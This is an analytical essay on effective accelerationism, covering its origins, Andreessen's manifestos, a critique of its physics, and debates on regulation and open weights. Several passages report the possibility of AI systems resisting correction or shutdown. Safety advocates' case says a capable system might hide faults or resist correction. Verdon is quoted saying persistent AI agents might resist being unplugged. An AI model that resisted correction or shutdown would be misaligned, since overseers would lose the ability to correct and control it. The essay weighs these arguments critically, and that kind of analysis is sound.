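# Effective accelerationism and AI risk

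## What is effective accelerationism, and what does it dispute?

Effective accelerationism, usually shortened to e/acc (pronounced "ee-ack"), is a movement that calls for the fastest possible technological progress, above all in artificial intelligence (AI). It began on Twitter in 2022. Its supporters oppose most regulation of AI, trust markets to find good uses for it, and think that fear of an AI catastrophe does more harm than AI will. Safety advocates consider the risks severe and want to slow AI development, regulate it or make it conditional on safety. The broader term "accelerationist" also covers the many people who argue for speed without using the e/acc label.

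### Origins

E/acc grew out of late-night voice chats on Twitter during the Covid pandemic. Nadia Asparouhova's *Tech Strikes Back*, a sympathetic account published in The New Atlantis in winter 2024, describes many participants as engineers at large technology companies who found their employers timid and bureaucratic, and who used pseudonyms to avoid trouble at work. One of them, who called himself Beff Jezos after the founder of Amazon, announced effective accelerationism in a tweet in May 2022. He later admitted it was partly a joke. The same month, he and three other pseudonymous authors, one of them known as Bayeslord, set out the idea in a newsletter. By July, Beff had also given the movement a philosophy drawn from physics. His *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* describes life, intelligence and capitalism as ways in which matter captures energy, and argues that people should speed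 that process up instead of trying to steer it from above.

The founders were also trying to raise morale. Beff recalled thinking, "let's make an ideology where the engineers and builders are heroes". Public criticism of the technology industry in the 2010s had left many of its workers ashamed of their work, and The New Atlantis credits this mood with spreading e/acc among people who had nothing to do with AI. That explanation seems plausible, and if it is right, the number of people who put "e/acc" in their profiles is a poor measure of how many had weighed the arguments on AI risk.

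The name is a jab at effective altruism, a movement that tries to use reason and evidence to do the most good. Effective altruists began with global poverty, but by 2019 their leading thinkers ranked rogue AI as the most pressing threat to humanity's survival this century, according to Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes*. Since 2016, their largest funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), has put more than $530 million into reducing risks from advanced AI. Justen discloses that the same funder supports his employer.

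Both camps trace back to the Extropians, a mailing list of technological optimists. Eliezer Yudkowsky, now among the best-known advocates of stopping AI development, belonged to it in the 1990s. In 1998 he declared that reaching the Singularity (the point at which machine intelligence overtakes ours) as fast as possible was the "Interim Meaning of Life". Justen dates the change in Yudkowsky's views to about 2001, when he began trying to work out how to design a benevolent AI and never found an answer that satisfied him.

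The other half of the name comes from the cultural theorist Benjamin Noys, who coined "accelerationism" in 2010 for a strand of French-influenced theory that sought to radicalise capitalism, on the view that worse was better. He later connected it with Nick Land, a British philosopher who had taught at the University of Warwick in the 1990s. *The no-human future* (2026), an Aeon essay by the philosopher Vincent Lê, presents Land's lifelong target as human narcissism, the belief that reality revolves around us. Land came to see capitalism's constant innovation, and the artificial superintelligence it would probably produce, as the force that would cure us of this belief. He did not think anyone was in a position to choose. In *A Quick and Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, he wrote that thinking takes time and that a public conversation about acceleration would begin "just in time to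 be too late".

Beff credits Land with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence. What e/acc dropped was the gloom. Land would firmly deny being an optimist, as d'Ancona, in *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*, points out, and Lê thinks the Silicon Valley version gets him wrong. (Security agencies also use "accelerationist" for white supremacists who hope to bring about social collapse. They are a separate group with opposite aims.)

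### How it reached a wider public

The launch of ChatGPT in late 2022 brought AI and its risks to public attention. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a safety organisation, published an open letter asking laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) puts the number of signatures at over 30,000. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

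Marc Andreessen replied on 6 June with *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay of nearly 7,000 words (Guzman, 2023, *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’*). He had co-founded the company behind the first widely used web browser and then the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which published the essay on its site. He called the idea of AI killing humanity a category error, accused large companies of using safety rules to shut out competitors, and named Chinese dominance of AI as the greatest danger.

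Andreessen's second essay, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published on 16 October 2023, was broader. It argued that technology is the only perpetual source of growth and that everything good follows from growth. He wrote that any slowing of AI would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, and called those deaths "a form of murder". He listed "existential risk" among the slogans of what he called a sixty-year campaign of demoralisation. The manifesto does not use the label e/acc, but in it Andreessen says he believes in "accelerationism", borrows Land's phrase "techno-capital machine", and begins his list of "patron saints" with the Twitter handles of Beff Jezos and Bayeslord. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) called the manifesto's attack on regulation bolder and brasher than anything Silicon Valley had heard for years, and noted that Chuck Schumer,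 then the Senate majority leader, listened to Andreessen.

In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and soon took him back. Molly White, in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, dates e/acc's arrival in the mainstream to that dispute, and dismisses both e/acc and effective altruism as thin philosophical cover for the industry's old impulses. On 1 December, the Forbes article *Who Is @BasedBeffJezos, The Leader Of The Tech Elite’s ‘E/Acc’ Movement?* (Baker-White, 2023) identified the pseudonymous Beff Jezos, against his will, as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist and former Google engineer who had founded an AI start-up, Extropic.

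Verdon builds hardware for AI and Andreessen invests in it, so both stand to profit from its fast development. Andreessen makes a similar charge against safety researchers, saying they are paid to be pessimists. We can't tell from either charge whether an argument is sound. Justen reports that fewer people use the label "effective accelerationism" now than at its peak in 2024, and that much of the movement's spirit has passed into a political grouping he calls the Tech Right.

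### The concepts in dispute

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. It is hard partly because human aims are too complicated to specify exactly, and partly because, as Bristow and colleagues stress, "what people intend" is ambiguous. A person's stated wishes, actual choices and real interests can all differ, and so can those of different people. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Burning Shore's *Existential* (2026) traces the term to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A person's p(doom) is their estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. This estimate is a judgement, and informed people differ enormously about it.

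Many arguments on both sides depend on expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value times its probability. A hypothetical project, for example, would save 1 million lives if it went well and kill 200 million people if it went badly.

- With a 1% chance of disaster: 0.99 × 1 million − 0.01 × 200 million = a loss of 1.01 million lives.
- With a 0.1% chance of disaster: 0.999 × 1 million − 0.001 × 200 million = a gain of about 0.8 million lives.

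The verdict in this example changes at a probability of about 0.5%, so it depends on whether the chance is 1% or 0.1%. Hardly anyone can say with confidence which is right for an unprecedented event, which is why much of the dispute over AI is about whether such estimates deserve any weight at all.

The precautionary principle is the rule that a serious possible harm can justify restraint before anyone has proved it. The principle needs no exact probability, which is both its appeal and the usual objection to it. Andreessen calls it "deeply immoral" and says it would have prevented nearly all progress since the taming of fire. He may be right about a strict version, since almost any invention might do serious harm. But a safety advocate doesn't need the principle to argue for slowing down, which has the higher expected value if the chance of disaster is high enough.

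Safety advocates argue that an AI system may learn to pursue goals its developers did not intend, because developers train modern systems rather than writing out their goals line by line. While a system is weak, people can notice the fault and correct it. A system more capable than its makers might hide the fault, resist correction or act too quickly for anyone to intervene, and a mistake on that scale may leave no second attempt. The argument does not require the system to be malicious or conscious. According to Bristow and colleagues, safety advocates add that AI capabilities are growing at an unpredictable pace, and that no method yet exists for ensuring that an AI's goals are compatible with humanity's. On this view, precautions must be in place before more capable systems are built.

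E/acc's founders accept more of this than their slogans suggest. Bayeslord has complained about people who say e/acc opposes alignment research, and has written that "reliability engineering is valuable work". According to The New Atlantis, Beff has repeatedly said the same. But the founders reject fear as the main guide to how fast the technology should move. They think people learn to handle a technology by building it, and that whoever gains the power to hold it back will misuse that power. Andreessen goes further and denies the premise that AI could have goals of its own.

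### Different reasons for speed

People who oppose slowing AI include at least four distinct groups, which give different reasons, some of them conflicting. Outsiders often treat them all as one group.

The founders want intelligence to spread through the universe, whatever it is made of. Beff writes that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". He considers himself a post-humanist and thinks consciousness will have to leave biological bodies behind to reach the stars. Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) concludes that the aim amounts to the replacement and extinction of humanity by machines. That overstates it, since Beff nowhere calls for humanity to die out, but he gives readers little reason to object if it did. He likens the wish to keep the human form central to the old belief that the Earth was the centre of the universe.

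Techno-optimist investors such as Andreessen want faster technological progress for the sake of human beings. In his manifesto, he hopes for a population of 50 billion or more and insists that the machines "work for us". He and Beff are allies, but they disagree about what AI is. Beff expects consciousness to appear once intelligence passes a certain scale. In an essay on the a16z site, Andreessen says that AI will not come alive any more than a toaster will. This is his main reason for not worrying about AI, and it is wrong if Beff is right.

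A third motive, common among officials, is to win a race with China. Justen places David Sacks, who was President Trump's AI and crypto czar when Justen wrote, in the Tech Right. He sums up that group's programme as America first, faster AI and no regulation. He also warns that nearly everyone in Washington cites the need to beat China to support incompatible policies. Some want to deny China advanced chips, while others want to sell them freely so that the world comes to depend on American technology.

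Others regard AI as an ordinary technology. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton argued in April 2025 that AI will transform society as electricity and the internet did, and that nobody should treat it as an impending superintelligence. Someone who agrees has little reason to support an emergency pause or join a cosmic mission. People who don't expect a catastrophe don't necessarily want less regulation, however. Bristow and colleagues describe a community of AI ethics researchers who think the chance of an uncontrollable AI is negligible but want firm rules because of discrimination, mistreatment of workers and the power of large companies.

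These differences matter when circumstances change. A reliable agreement between the United States and China to slow down would remove the officials' main reason for haste, but not the founders'. Clear evidence that AI systems form goals of their own would badly damage Andreessen's case, but Beff already expects machines to develop minds.

In public debate the reasons usually arrive together, and few people hold all of them with equal conviction. Put as strongly and briefly as possible, the accelerationist case makes four claims:

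1. Technological progress is good and natural: it has lifted humanity out of poverty, it continues the process that produced life and intelligence, and delaying it costs lives.
2. Competition among many developers protects people better than control by a government or a few licensed companies.
3. Catastrophe from AI is speculative, and a harm that nobody can test for should not outweigh benefits that people can already see.
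4. Rivals, China above all, will not wait, so a country that slows down only lets someone less trustworthy reach the technology first.

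## Does the founders' argument from physics and evolution support speed?

Beff wrote the founding text of July 2022 as a list of quick notes, so readers have to assemble the argument for themselves. It runs roughly like this:

1. Matter that is out of equilibrium rearranges itself to capture more free energy (energy that can do work) and turn it into entropy (roughly, disorder).
2. Life is a product of this tendency, evolution is a special case of it, and intelligence is a version that works faster.
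3. Companies, states and markets adapt in the same way on a larger scale, so capitalism is a form of intelligence.
4. The universe therefore favours, exponentially, futures with bigger and smarter civilisations that capture more energy.
5. People should follow this "will of the universe" and help the process go faster.

Steps 1 to 4 are claims of fact, and most of their authority comes from physics. Step 5 is about what people ought to do.

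### What the physics establishes

Newton's laws work equally well forwards and backwards in time, yet nobody has seen a billiard ball that rolled to a stop start up again by itself. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a critique of e/acc's physics on the forum LessWrong, uses this example. Friction has turned the ball's motion into heat in the cloth, and the atoms of the cloth would have to kick the ball in concert to send it back. In 1999 the physicist Gavin Crooks gave an exact formula for how unlikely such a reversal is. For any path that a system takes while in contact with surroundings at temperature T:

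P(path) / P(same path in reverse) = exp(Q / kT)

Q is the heat released into the surroundings along the path, and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. A process that releases 10 kT of heat is about 22,000 times as likely to run forwards from its start as backwards from its end.

The formula compares a path's probability only with that of its own reverse, so it doesn't imply that whatever releases the most heat is the most likely to happen. Suppose a system can do A, which releases 20 kT, or B, which releases 5 kT. The formula allows A a 1% chance and B a 50% chance, as long as A's chance of running backwards is about 2 in 100 billion and B's is about 1 in 300. A would then be much harder to undo than B, but fifty times less likely to happen.

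Beff derives his first premise from what he calls the "Jarzynski-Crooks fluctuation dissipation theorem". No single theorem has that name, and none of the three results it combines ranks possible futures. The Jarzynski equality, from 1997, lets physicists calculate a difference in free energy by averaging over many repetitions of a process, however violent the process is. It follows from Crooks's result, so treating those two as one is a small mistake. The fluctuation-dissipation theorem is decades older and relates a system's response to a gentle push to its fluctuations when left alone.

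The work that Beff cites is by Jeremy England, a physicist who was then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. England (2012), in *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, considered a bacterium that divides in a warm broth. The reverse process, in which one of the two cells falls apart into exactly the food it was made from, is possible in principle but absurdly unlikely. By averaging over all the microscopic ways in which the division could happen, he arrived at a minimum for the heat it gives off:

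Q / kT + ΔS ≥ ln(1 / P(reverse))

ΔS is the change in entropy inside the system, in units of k. For a simple replicator that copies itself at rate g and falls apart at rate δ, the right-hand side becomes ln(g / δ). So a replicator that copies itself faster, or lasts longer, has to produce more entropy. England applied this to a self-copying RNA molecule that doubles every hour and has a half-life of four years, and calculated that the reaction must release at least 7 kilocalories of heat per mole. Experiments suggest that it releases about 10. DNA is far more durable, so the same reaction with DNA would have to release at least 16, which is more than it can supply.

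This is a lower limit on the heat that replication must release, and it doesn't imply that replicators tend to release more. England was struck by how little heat the bacterium *E. coli* wastes, which by his figures is less than three times the minimum. The most that accelerationists can take from the bound is Ruelle's (2015) conclusion, in *Biology and nonequilibrium*, that a replicator that gives off more heat has the potential to grow faster. Ruelle, a mathematical physicist, rederived England's general relation by another route and thought the ideas behind it serious.

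The bound is harder to defend when applied to biology. England defined decay as a return to the exact ingredients, and Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, argues that nothing can both copy itself and decay in that sense at fixed rates per individual. If it could, the minimum entropy per copy would rise with the logarithm of the population, and no finite amount would be enough for every population size. Real organisms instead break down into waste through a separate chemical process. When Kolchinsky put the actual death rate of *E. coli* into the formula, the minimum came out at 7.6 kT per division, less than the energy from one molecule of ATP, the cell's fuel. The bacterium actually dissipates about 330 billion kT, so the bound is too low by a factor of tens of billions to be useful for understanding how bacteria grow. This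 criticism concerns one application of the Crooks relation and doesn't challenge the relation itself.

"Dissipative adaptation" is a later and bolder idea, and it is closer to what the founders need. Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, asked which of two different outcomes, A or B, a system driven by an outside force is more likely to reach. They found that the logarithm of P(A) / P(B) is the sum of four terms. A is favoured

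- if more microscopic arrangements count as A;
- if A is easier to reverse, which usually means that the barriers on the way to it are low;
- if reaching A dissipates more heat on average;
- if that heat varies less from one path to another.

In a sense, driven matter tends towards states that form by absorbing and dissipating energy reliably, even if nothing reproduces. This result is surprising, but it holds only when the first two terms are equal, and in real systems they rarely are. The paper gives "two significant reasons to doubt that it could be at all useful". First, applying the formula requires the probabilities of reversal, and to find those you need to know every rate in the system, in which case you might as well simulate the whole thing. Second, the averages depend on freak events too rare to measure. Perunov and colleagues get round the second problem by counting only likely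 paths, but the first remains.

England himself was cautious about the idea. In a 2015 paper, quoted in a comment under *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, he wrote that it should seem "too simple an idea to be true", because the reality is more complicated. He wrote this seven years before e/acc existed, so he was not judging the movement, but his wording is much less confident than "exponentially favors".

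### From driven matter to the whole universe

England's theory applies to systems that receive usable energy from an outside source and can release heat into their surroundings. The Earth qualifies, since it absorbs sunlight and radiates heat into space. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* points out that the universe as a whole does not qualify, because as far as we know nothing outside it supplies energy. Step 4 makes a claim about the universe, so it goes beyond the theory meant to support it.

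Even on Earth, life makes less difference than the argument suggests. A planet turns sunlight into heat whether or not anything lives on it. Lifeless Mercury is smaller than Earth but closer to the Sun, so it receives and dissipates roughly the same total solar energy. A forest does absorb more light than bare sand, so the surface matters somewhat. But whether life appears at all depends on chemistry and temperature, and even with the formula, we still have to work out their effects in the usual way.

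If the universe's purpose were to produce entropy, living things would be a poor way to do it. The same essay reviews published estimates of where the entropy of the observable universe is. The ten largest items span forty-four orders of magnitude, with the cosmic horizon and black holes at the top, and none has the sort of chemistry that could give rise to life. Dropping a supply of nutrients into a black hole as heavy as a star would produce more entropy than letting bacteria grow on them. I find this the most damaging of the essay's points because it accepts the founders' measure.

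Evolution doesn't fill the gap. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more offspring in a particular environment, and that is often something simpler. Fish that settle in dark caves, for example, tend to lose their eyes. According to the notes, higher forms of intelligence will be "naturally statistically favored". But in a 2026 episode of the podcast Manifold, Guillaume Verdon, the physicist behind the Beff pseudonym, said that human biology has barely explored how intelligent it could become, and that he didn't think evolution had been selecting for that.

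The argument extends to markets by analogy. Beff writes of "utility/energy" as if the two were interchangeable, but customers pay for usefulness, and a firm that makes the same product with less energy usually beats one that uses more. Markets may well be good at processing information, as many economists believe, but that is a case from economics that thermodynamics does not strengthen.

Some sympathisers have doubts about the physics too. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023) supports aligning ourselves with the will of the universe, but says that explaining how life and consciousness emerge will probably take new physics, perhaps very different from today's.

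### From what is favoured to what is good

Even if all of this were wrong and the universe did favour larger civilisations that use more energy, it wouldn't follow that we should help. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume pointed out that we can't derive what ought to be from what is without also assuming some value. For most of history, a large share of children died of natural causes in infancy, and nobody thinks it was wrong to change that with medicine. A reader made the same point in a comment on Beff's notes, with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer on the grounds that it is the will of the universe for the nutrients in her body to return to the soil.

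Verdon answered in 2026 that physics can supply the value. On Manifold he called e/acc a framework for working out "what is moral from first principles", and proposed measuring a civilisation's progress by how much free energy it captures. He prefers this to measuring pleasure and suffering because he thinks energy is an objective quantity in physics and suffering isn't. But the fact that a quantity such as energy or mass can be measured objectively doesn't make more of it good.

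The measure has also shifted since 2022. The notes praised life for converting free energy into entropy, whereas Verdon now talks mainly about capturing energy to persist and grow, and about how long a civilisation can hold together. This version avoids the objection about black holes, since a black hole does nothing useful with the energy it absorbs. It also moves away from England's theory, which was about dissipation, and towards the neuroscientist Karl Friston, who describes living things as systems that act to avoid surprise. Friston's "free energy" is a statistical measure of how badly a system predicts its surroundings, and in his theory organisms minimise it. Verdon wants to capture free energy in the ordinary physical sense. He says that the two are correlated and that he is working on papers with people from Friston's school, so the link may be real, but the shared name doesn't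 establish it. Persistence doesn't always require much energy use, since a dormant bacterial spore survives while using almost none.

Later in the interview he names a different goal, saying that more intelligence for civilisation is "the ultimate good". He calculates this intelligence by multiplying the energy a civilisation uses by the intelligence it gets from each watt. Energy is then only a means, and the argument rests on a love of intelligence, which he added to the physics himself. His position is coherent, but it gives somebody who cares more about people than about intelligence no reason to change their mind.

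He also replies with an appeal to selection. People who embrace technology will prosper and pass on their genes and ideas, he argues, while the genes and ideas of those who retreat from it will die out, so being an accelerationist is a "literal evolutionary advantage". This might be true, but it is a prediction about which values will become common, and a brutal ideology could become common through conquest without being right. As advice, it works only for someone who wants descendants or influence, and only if acceleration doesn't lead to machines that displace both.

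The interview also includes a more modest argument that doesn't depend on any of this. It is that a civilisation that stops advancing will eventually face a threat, such as an asteroid, that it could have handled only with better technology. This is a good reason to keep making progress but a weak reason to hurry, because asteroids large enough to end civilisation are so rare that a ten-year delay would hardly change the risk.

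### Why an inevitable process would need help

In *E/acc rising*, Santiago Cortés quotes the e/acc manifesto's claim that the engine of technocapitalism "cannot be stopped". In 2026 Verdon still called progress inevitable and tied it to the second law of thermodynamics. If progress is inevitable, it is hard to see what purpose the movement serves. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* argues that if we can choose whether to follow the universe's preference, that preference can't be very strong.

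Verdon tells Manifold's listeners, "You don't actually have the power to stop progress", but later in the same conversation he says that "the world is way more steerable than you think". He credits e/acc with holding back heavy regulation of AI, at least for now, and thinks things would have gone badly if nobody had.

These can be reconciled. He allows for "fluctuations", and says that people can still avoid causing needless suffering on the way to a future that will come regardless. On this reading, the outcome is fixed, but its timing and the path to it are not. That position is coherent and gives activists something to do, but it gives up most of the support that physics was meant to provide. Safety advocates are also arguing about the timing and the path, and if the outcome really is fixed, a delay of a few years can't prevent it.

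A practical version of "resistance is futile" is harder to dismiss. Verdon's slogan is "accelerate or die", and Hsu, the physicist who hosts the podcast, illustrates it with a world in which one region slows AI down, another doesn't, and the slower one becomes irrelevant. This may be right, but it depends on what rivals do and whether they can reach an agreement, which can't be derived from a theorem about heat.

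### What would count as a loss

The founders' values matter more for AI risk than their physics does. Someone who is loyal to intelligence, whatever it is made of, could consider a future in which machines have replaced us a success. So two people could both put p(doom) at 20% and still disagree about whether to go ahead with AI development, because they disagree about how bad that outcome would be.

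In the notes, Beff defended this attitude by arguing that we would never have existed if every species in our family tree had feared evolutionary forks. That is true, but evolution looks good to us because we benefited from it. Our existence doesn't show that the species that died out had any reason to welcome the process.

In 2026, Hsu asked Verdon what he would say to someone who felt that nothing could make up for the disappearance of humans. Verdon replied that he understood the feeling, because evolution selects for creatures that want their own kind to continue, but that people should step back and take an impartial view. But this explanation applies to all our values. Evolution presumably also gave us our admiration for intelligence and growth, so if an evolutionary origin discredits the wish for humans to continue, it discredits that admiration too.

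He does not want people to be wiped out, and his emphasis has changed. In 2022 he wrote mostly about carrying consciousness over to new materials. In 2026 he talks at length about longer lives, better health and using AI to help engineer human genes, and says he wants humans and machines to live in symbiosis. He expects some people to stay biological, others to merge with machines, and some machines to go their own way, and is "at peace with all these paths". He says he used to favour no central control at all, but now thinks "maybe we can have some regulation for AI", though not until people understand the technology better. Some of the difference may be in tone, because he describes Beff as a character he created to take the opposite extreme from the prevailing view. He is still committed to a morality that gives biology no special status.

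That commitment is far more attractive if our successors have experiences. A galaxy of machines that calculate brilliantly but feel nothing would be a bleak future. Only one sentence in the notes addresses this possibility. Beff wrote that there is no need to worry about "zombie" intelligence because it would be at a thermodynamic and evolutionary disadvantage compared with conscious forms.

He gives no evidence for this, and it is hard to see what could support it. Selection acts on what a system does and the resources it uses. Two machines that behave identically and use the same power are equally fit, whether or not one of them feels anything. If consciousness takes extra energy, the zombie has the advantage. If consciousness comes automatically with enough intelligence, as Beff expects, there would be no highly intelligent zombies to outcompete. But that is in doubt, and the notes assume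 it without argument.

The best evidence for Beff's view is that animals evolved consciousness, which suggests that it was useful, or at least a by-product of something useful, in brains made of neurons. Nobody knows whether this carries over to silicon. His own theory contains a counterexample, since he treats companies and states as competing intelligent organisms, and hardly anyone believes that a company feels anything beyond what its staff feel. Even if conscious minds would win in the long run, zombies might eliminate them first.

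So the founders have a reason for caution that doesn't depend on attachment to the human form. If the zombie claim is false, a fast and careless transition could extinguish the "light of consciousness" they want to carry to the stars, which would be a catastrophe by their own standards.

The founders' evolutionary theory, as Verdon presents it, is that competition favours whatever is best at persisting, and that this is true of all matter. If he is right, we should expect competition among long-lived AI agents to produce the self-preserving machines that safety advocates fear. On Manifold, Verdon says that today's AI systems have "little to no interest in self-persistence", because they start up, do some work from a set of notes and shut down again. He accepts that if this changes, they might come to want to persist, and would then resist humans who tried to unplug them. His answer is that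 markets can align the interests of humans and machines, as they already lead self-interested strangers to cooperate.

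## Why do accelerationists trust competition and open release more than regulation?

Verdon's hope that markets will keep machines cooperative reflects a wider accelerationist belief that many competing developers will handle a new technology better than any authority could. Accelerationists give three main reasons: variety helps a society adapt, established companies tend to gain control of the rules meant to restrain them, and a government could enforce a ban on AI only by watching everyone.

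### Variety and adaptation

Beff bases his case for markets on a theorem that the statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. According to Fisher, natural selection raises a population's mean fitness at a rate equal to the additive genetic variance in fitness. Fitness is the rate at which an organism leaves descendants. The additive genetic variance is the part of the variation in fitness that comes from genes acting separately, which parents reliably pass on. If all organisms in a population are equally fit, selection cannot raise the mean. Beff concludes that heavy regulation slows civilisation down because it suppresses variety.

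A version of the theorem does apply to companies. Suppose that company i has a share pᵢ of an industry and grows at a constant rate rᵢ. The industry's average growth rate, r̄, is the sum of pᵢrᵢ. Each company's share changes at the rate pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄), so the average changes at the rate

dr̄/dt = Σ pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)rᵢ = variance of r

If half of an industry grows at 10% a year and the other half at 2%, the industry's average growth rate starts at 6% and rises by about 0.16 percentage points in the first year, because the faster half becomes a larger share of the total. If every company grew at 6%, the average would stay at 6%. This is a real argument against rules that force every company to do things the same way, and it doesn't depend on whether the universe has a goal.

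The theorem doesn't show that free markets preserve variety, though. In the example, the faster half ends up with almost the whole industry, and the variance falls towards zero. Living things get new variation from mutation, but markets rely on new companies, which a dominant company can often buy or shut out, so someone could cite Fisher just as well in favour of antitrust law. A company can also grow without serving the public, by leaving other people to pay for the damage it does or by taking a gamble that has not gone wrong yet.

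Fisher's result also leaves out changes in the environment, including those that competitors cause. Trees in a forest shade one another, so selection favours taller trees, yet the forest as a whole gets no more light and puts a great deal of wood into trunks. AI developers who shorten their safety tests because their rivals have done so could likewise gain no advantage. A larger problem is that selection can correct only mistakes that leave survivors. When a restaurant fails, the others carry on. If one AI developer's mistake could harm everybody, more variety among developers makes it more likely that at least one is careless enough to make it.

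Beff has another argument, which doesn't depend on the theorem and resembles the economist Friedrich Hayek's case against central planning. He argues that officials see only part of what is happening, information gets worse as it travels up a hierarchy, and corruption at the top damages everything below. Andreessen gives an example in Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, where he complains that officials kept pandemic rules such as standing six feet apart after it was clear that the virus travelled through the air. He goes too far in dismissing masks altogether, since a well-fitting respirator filters out most airborne particles, but he is right that officials can be slow to drop a rule that no longer makes sense.

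These objections work best against detailed planning, because setting a limit takes less knowledge. A fire inspector can insist on a second exit without predicting where a fire will start. Beff likes the idea of "network states", societies that would try out different systems of government and compete for members. That might be a good way to discover which rules work, but it can't deal with a harm that crosses borders.

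### Who ends up writing the rules

In his 2023 essay for a16z, Andreessen warns about an alliance of "Baptists" and "Bootleggers", a pairing the economist Bruce Yandle introduced in 1983. Baptists supported bans on alcohol because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers gained because the bans removed their legal competitors. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists sincerely fear AI, while the Bootleggers are executives who would profit if regulation kept start-ups out. He thinks the Bootleggers usually win, even when the Baptists are right about the danger.

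His example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed after the financial crisis. Its supporters promised to deal with banks that were "too big to fail", but Andreessen says the big banks co-opted the law and are now much larger. They have grown, but some of that growth came before the Act, when strong banks bought failing ones, as JPMorgan did with Bear Stearns and Washington Mutual in 2008. The Act also put its strictest requirements on the largest banks, which they are unlikely to have chosen. Compliance costs small banks more in proportion to their size, so Andreessen may be right about the Act's effect on competition. To prove that the big banks co-opted the law, he would need to show that they grew more than they would have without it.

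Even if this example is weak, regulatory capture is a common failure, and it should affect which rules safety advocates ask for. If a committee grants licences at its discretion, established companies can help set the conditions their future competitors must meet. A testing requirement for only the most expensive models would fall mostly on the established companies themselves.

In July 2026, US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. In response, a16z, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other organisations signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter opposing such restrictions. By August it had 235 signatories, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Most of them have no connection with e/acc, but their case for openness is much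 the same as the accelerationists'.

If the simplest version of Andreessen's theory were right, companies that sell closed models, which customers can use only through the developer, would have welcomed restrictions on their free competitors. OpenAI and Google sell mostly closed models, yet *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (Axios, 2026) reported that both joined the letter within days. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, suggests that they reconsidered because news coverage had come to focus on their absence.

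Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *Our position on open-weights models* that the company had never called for a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He does want mandatory safety tests for all models, open or closed, before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026). A rich company could afford such tests more easily than a small one that gives its model away, so suspicion of Anthropic is reasonable. But there are potential bootleggers on both sides, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models.

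### The fear of concentrated power

Andreessen expects AI to become "the control layer for everything in the world", and he doesn't want a small group to decide what it may say. He argues from his experience of social media that once a platform has a system for removing the worst content, governments and activists press it to remove more and more. That pressure is real, but he goes too far in calling this slippery slope "an inevitability", since Meta ended its American fact-checking programme in 2025.

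Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes a more careful case in *My techno-optimism* (2023). Even the worst dictators could not watch everybody, and they depended on soldiers who might refuse to fire. AI could let a regime watch everybody by interpreting surveillance data automatically, and robot armies could replace the soldiers, so the regime might never fall. When Buterin wrote, OpenAI served more than 100 million customers with about 500 employees, and he feared that a political elite of 500 could control a country in the same way.

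This is the strongest reason to distrust a government monopoly on AI, but it supports spreading power, not necessarily moving faster. Buterin asked people on three platforms whether they would rather see a dangerous technology monopolised or delayed by ten years. An overwhelming majority chose the delay over each of the three monopolists he offered. His followers are not a representative sample, and they probably distrust central authority more than most people do, which makes their willingness to wait more interesting. A race could also produce the monopoly that accelerationists fear, if the winner's lead became large enough.

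Andreessen argues that because AI consists of maths and code, which are much easier to get than plutonium, stopping people from building it would require a world government to monitor every computer. He says we "would not have a society left to protect" under such a government.

Andreessen is convincing about models that people have already downloaded, but less so about the most advanced new ones, because training those takes huge data centres full of specialised chips, which governments could inspect without looking at anyone's laptop. This would get harder over time, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. A government that wanted to maintain the same limit on capability would have to inspect smaller and smaller machines. A permanent ban might therefore need the kind of surveillance that Andreessen describes, but a temporary restriction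 or a safety test would not. If nobody can recall a model after its release, as he implies, that is a good reason to test it beforehand.

### Can many AI systems keep one another in check?

Andreessen discusses five AI risks before he turns to China, and he accepts only one of them, that AI will help bad people do bad things. He proposes that the police and courts deal with it using existing law, since hacking, theft and terrorism are already crimes and he knows of no proposed misuse that isn't. He also wants governments and companies to use AI for defence. For example, cryptographic signatures could let people prove that a video is real, and AI could help protect computer networks and detect biological threats.

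Nvidia's letter adds that openness is a safeguard. Closed models can fail in ways that outsiders can't see, and if society depends on only a few of them, each is a single point of failure. With open weights, many researchers can look for faults, and defenders can use models as capable as the attackers'. The letter also admits that a developer loses control of the weights after release and that modified copies are hard to trace.

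For ordinary software, this is a plausible plan. Owners can find flaws with the same skills attackers use, and a company can send a repair to millions of machines at almost no cost. Even here, defenders aren't certain to have the advantage. *Anthropic's Amodei defends open-weight stance following critique from Palantir's Karp* (Revell, 2026) reports that Amodei disputes the claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more. Hospitals and small businesses often install repairs late, so attackers could do a lot of harm before defenders caught up.

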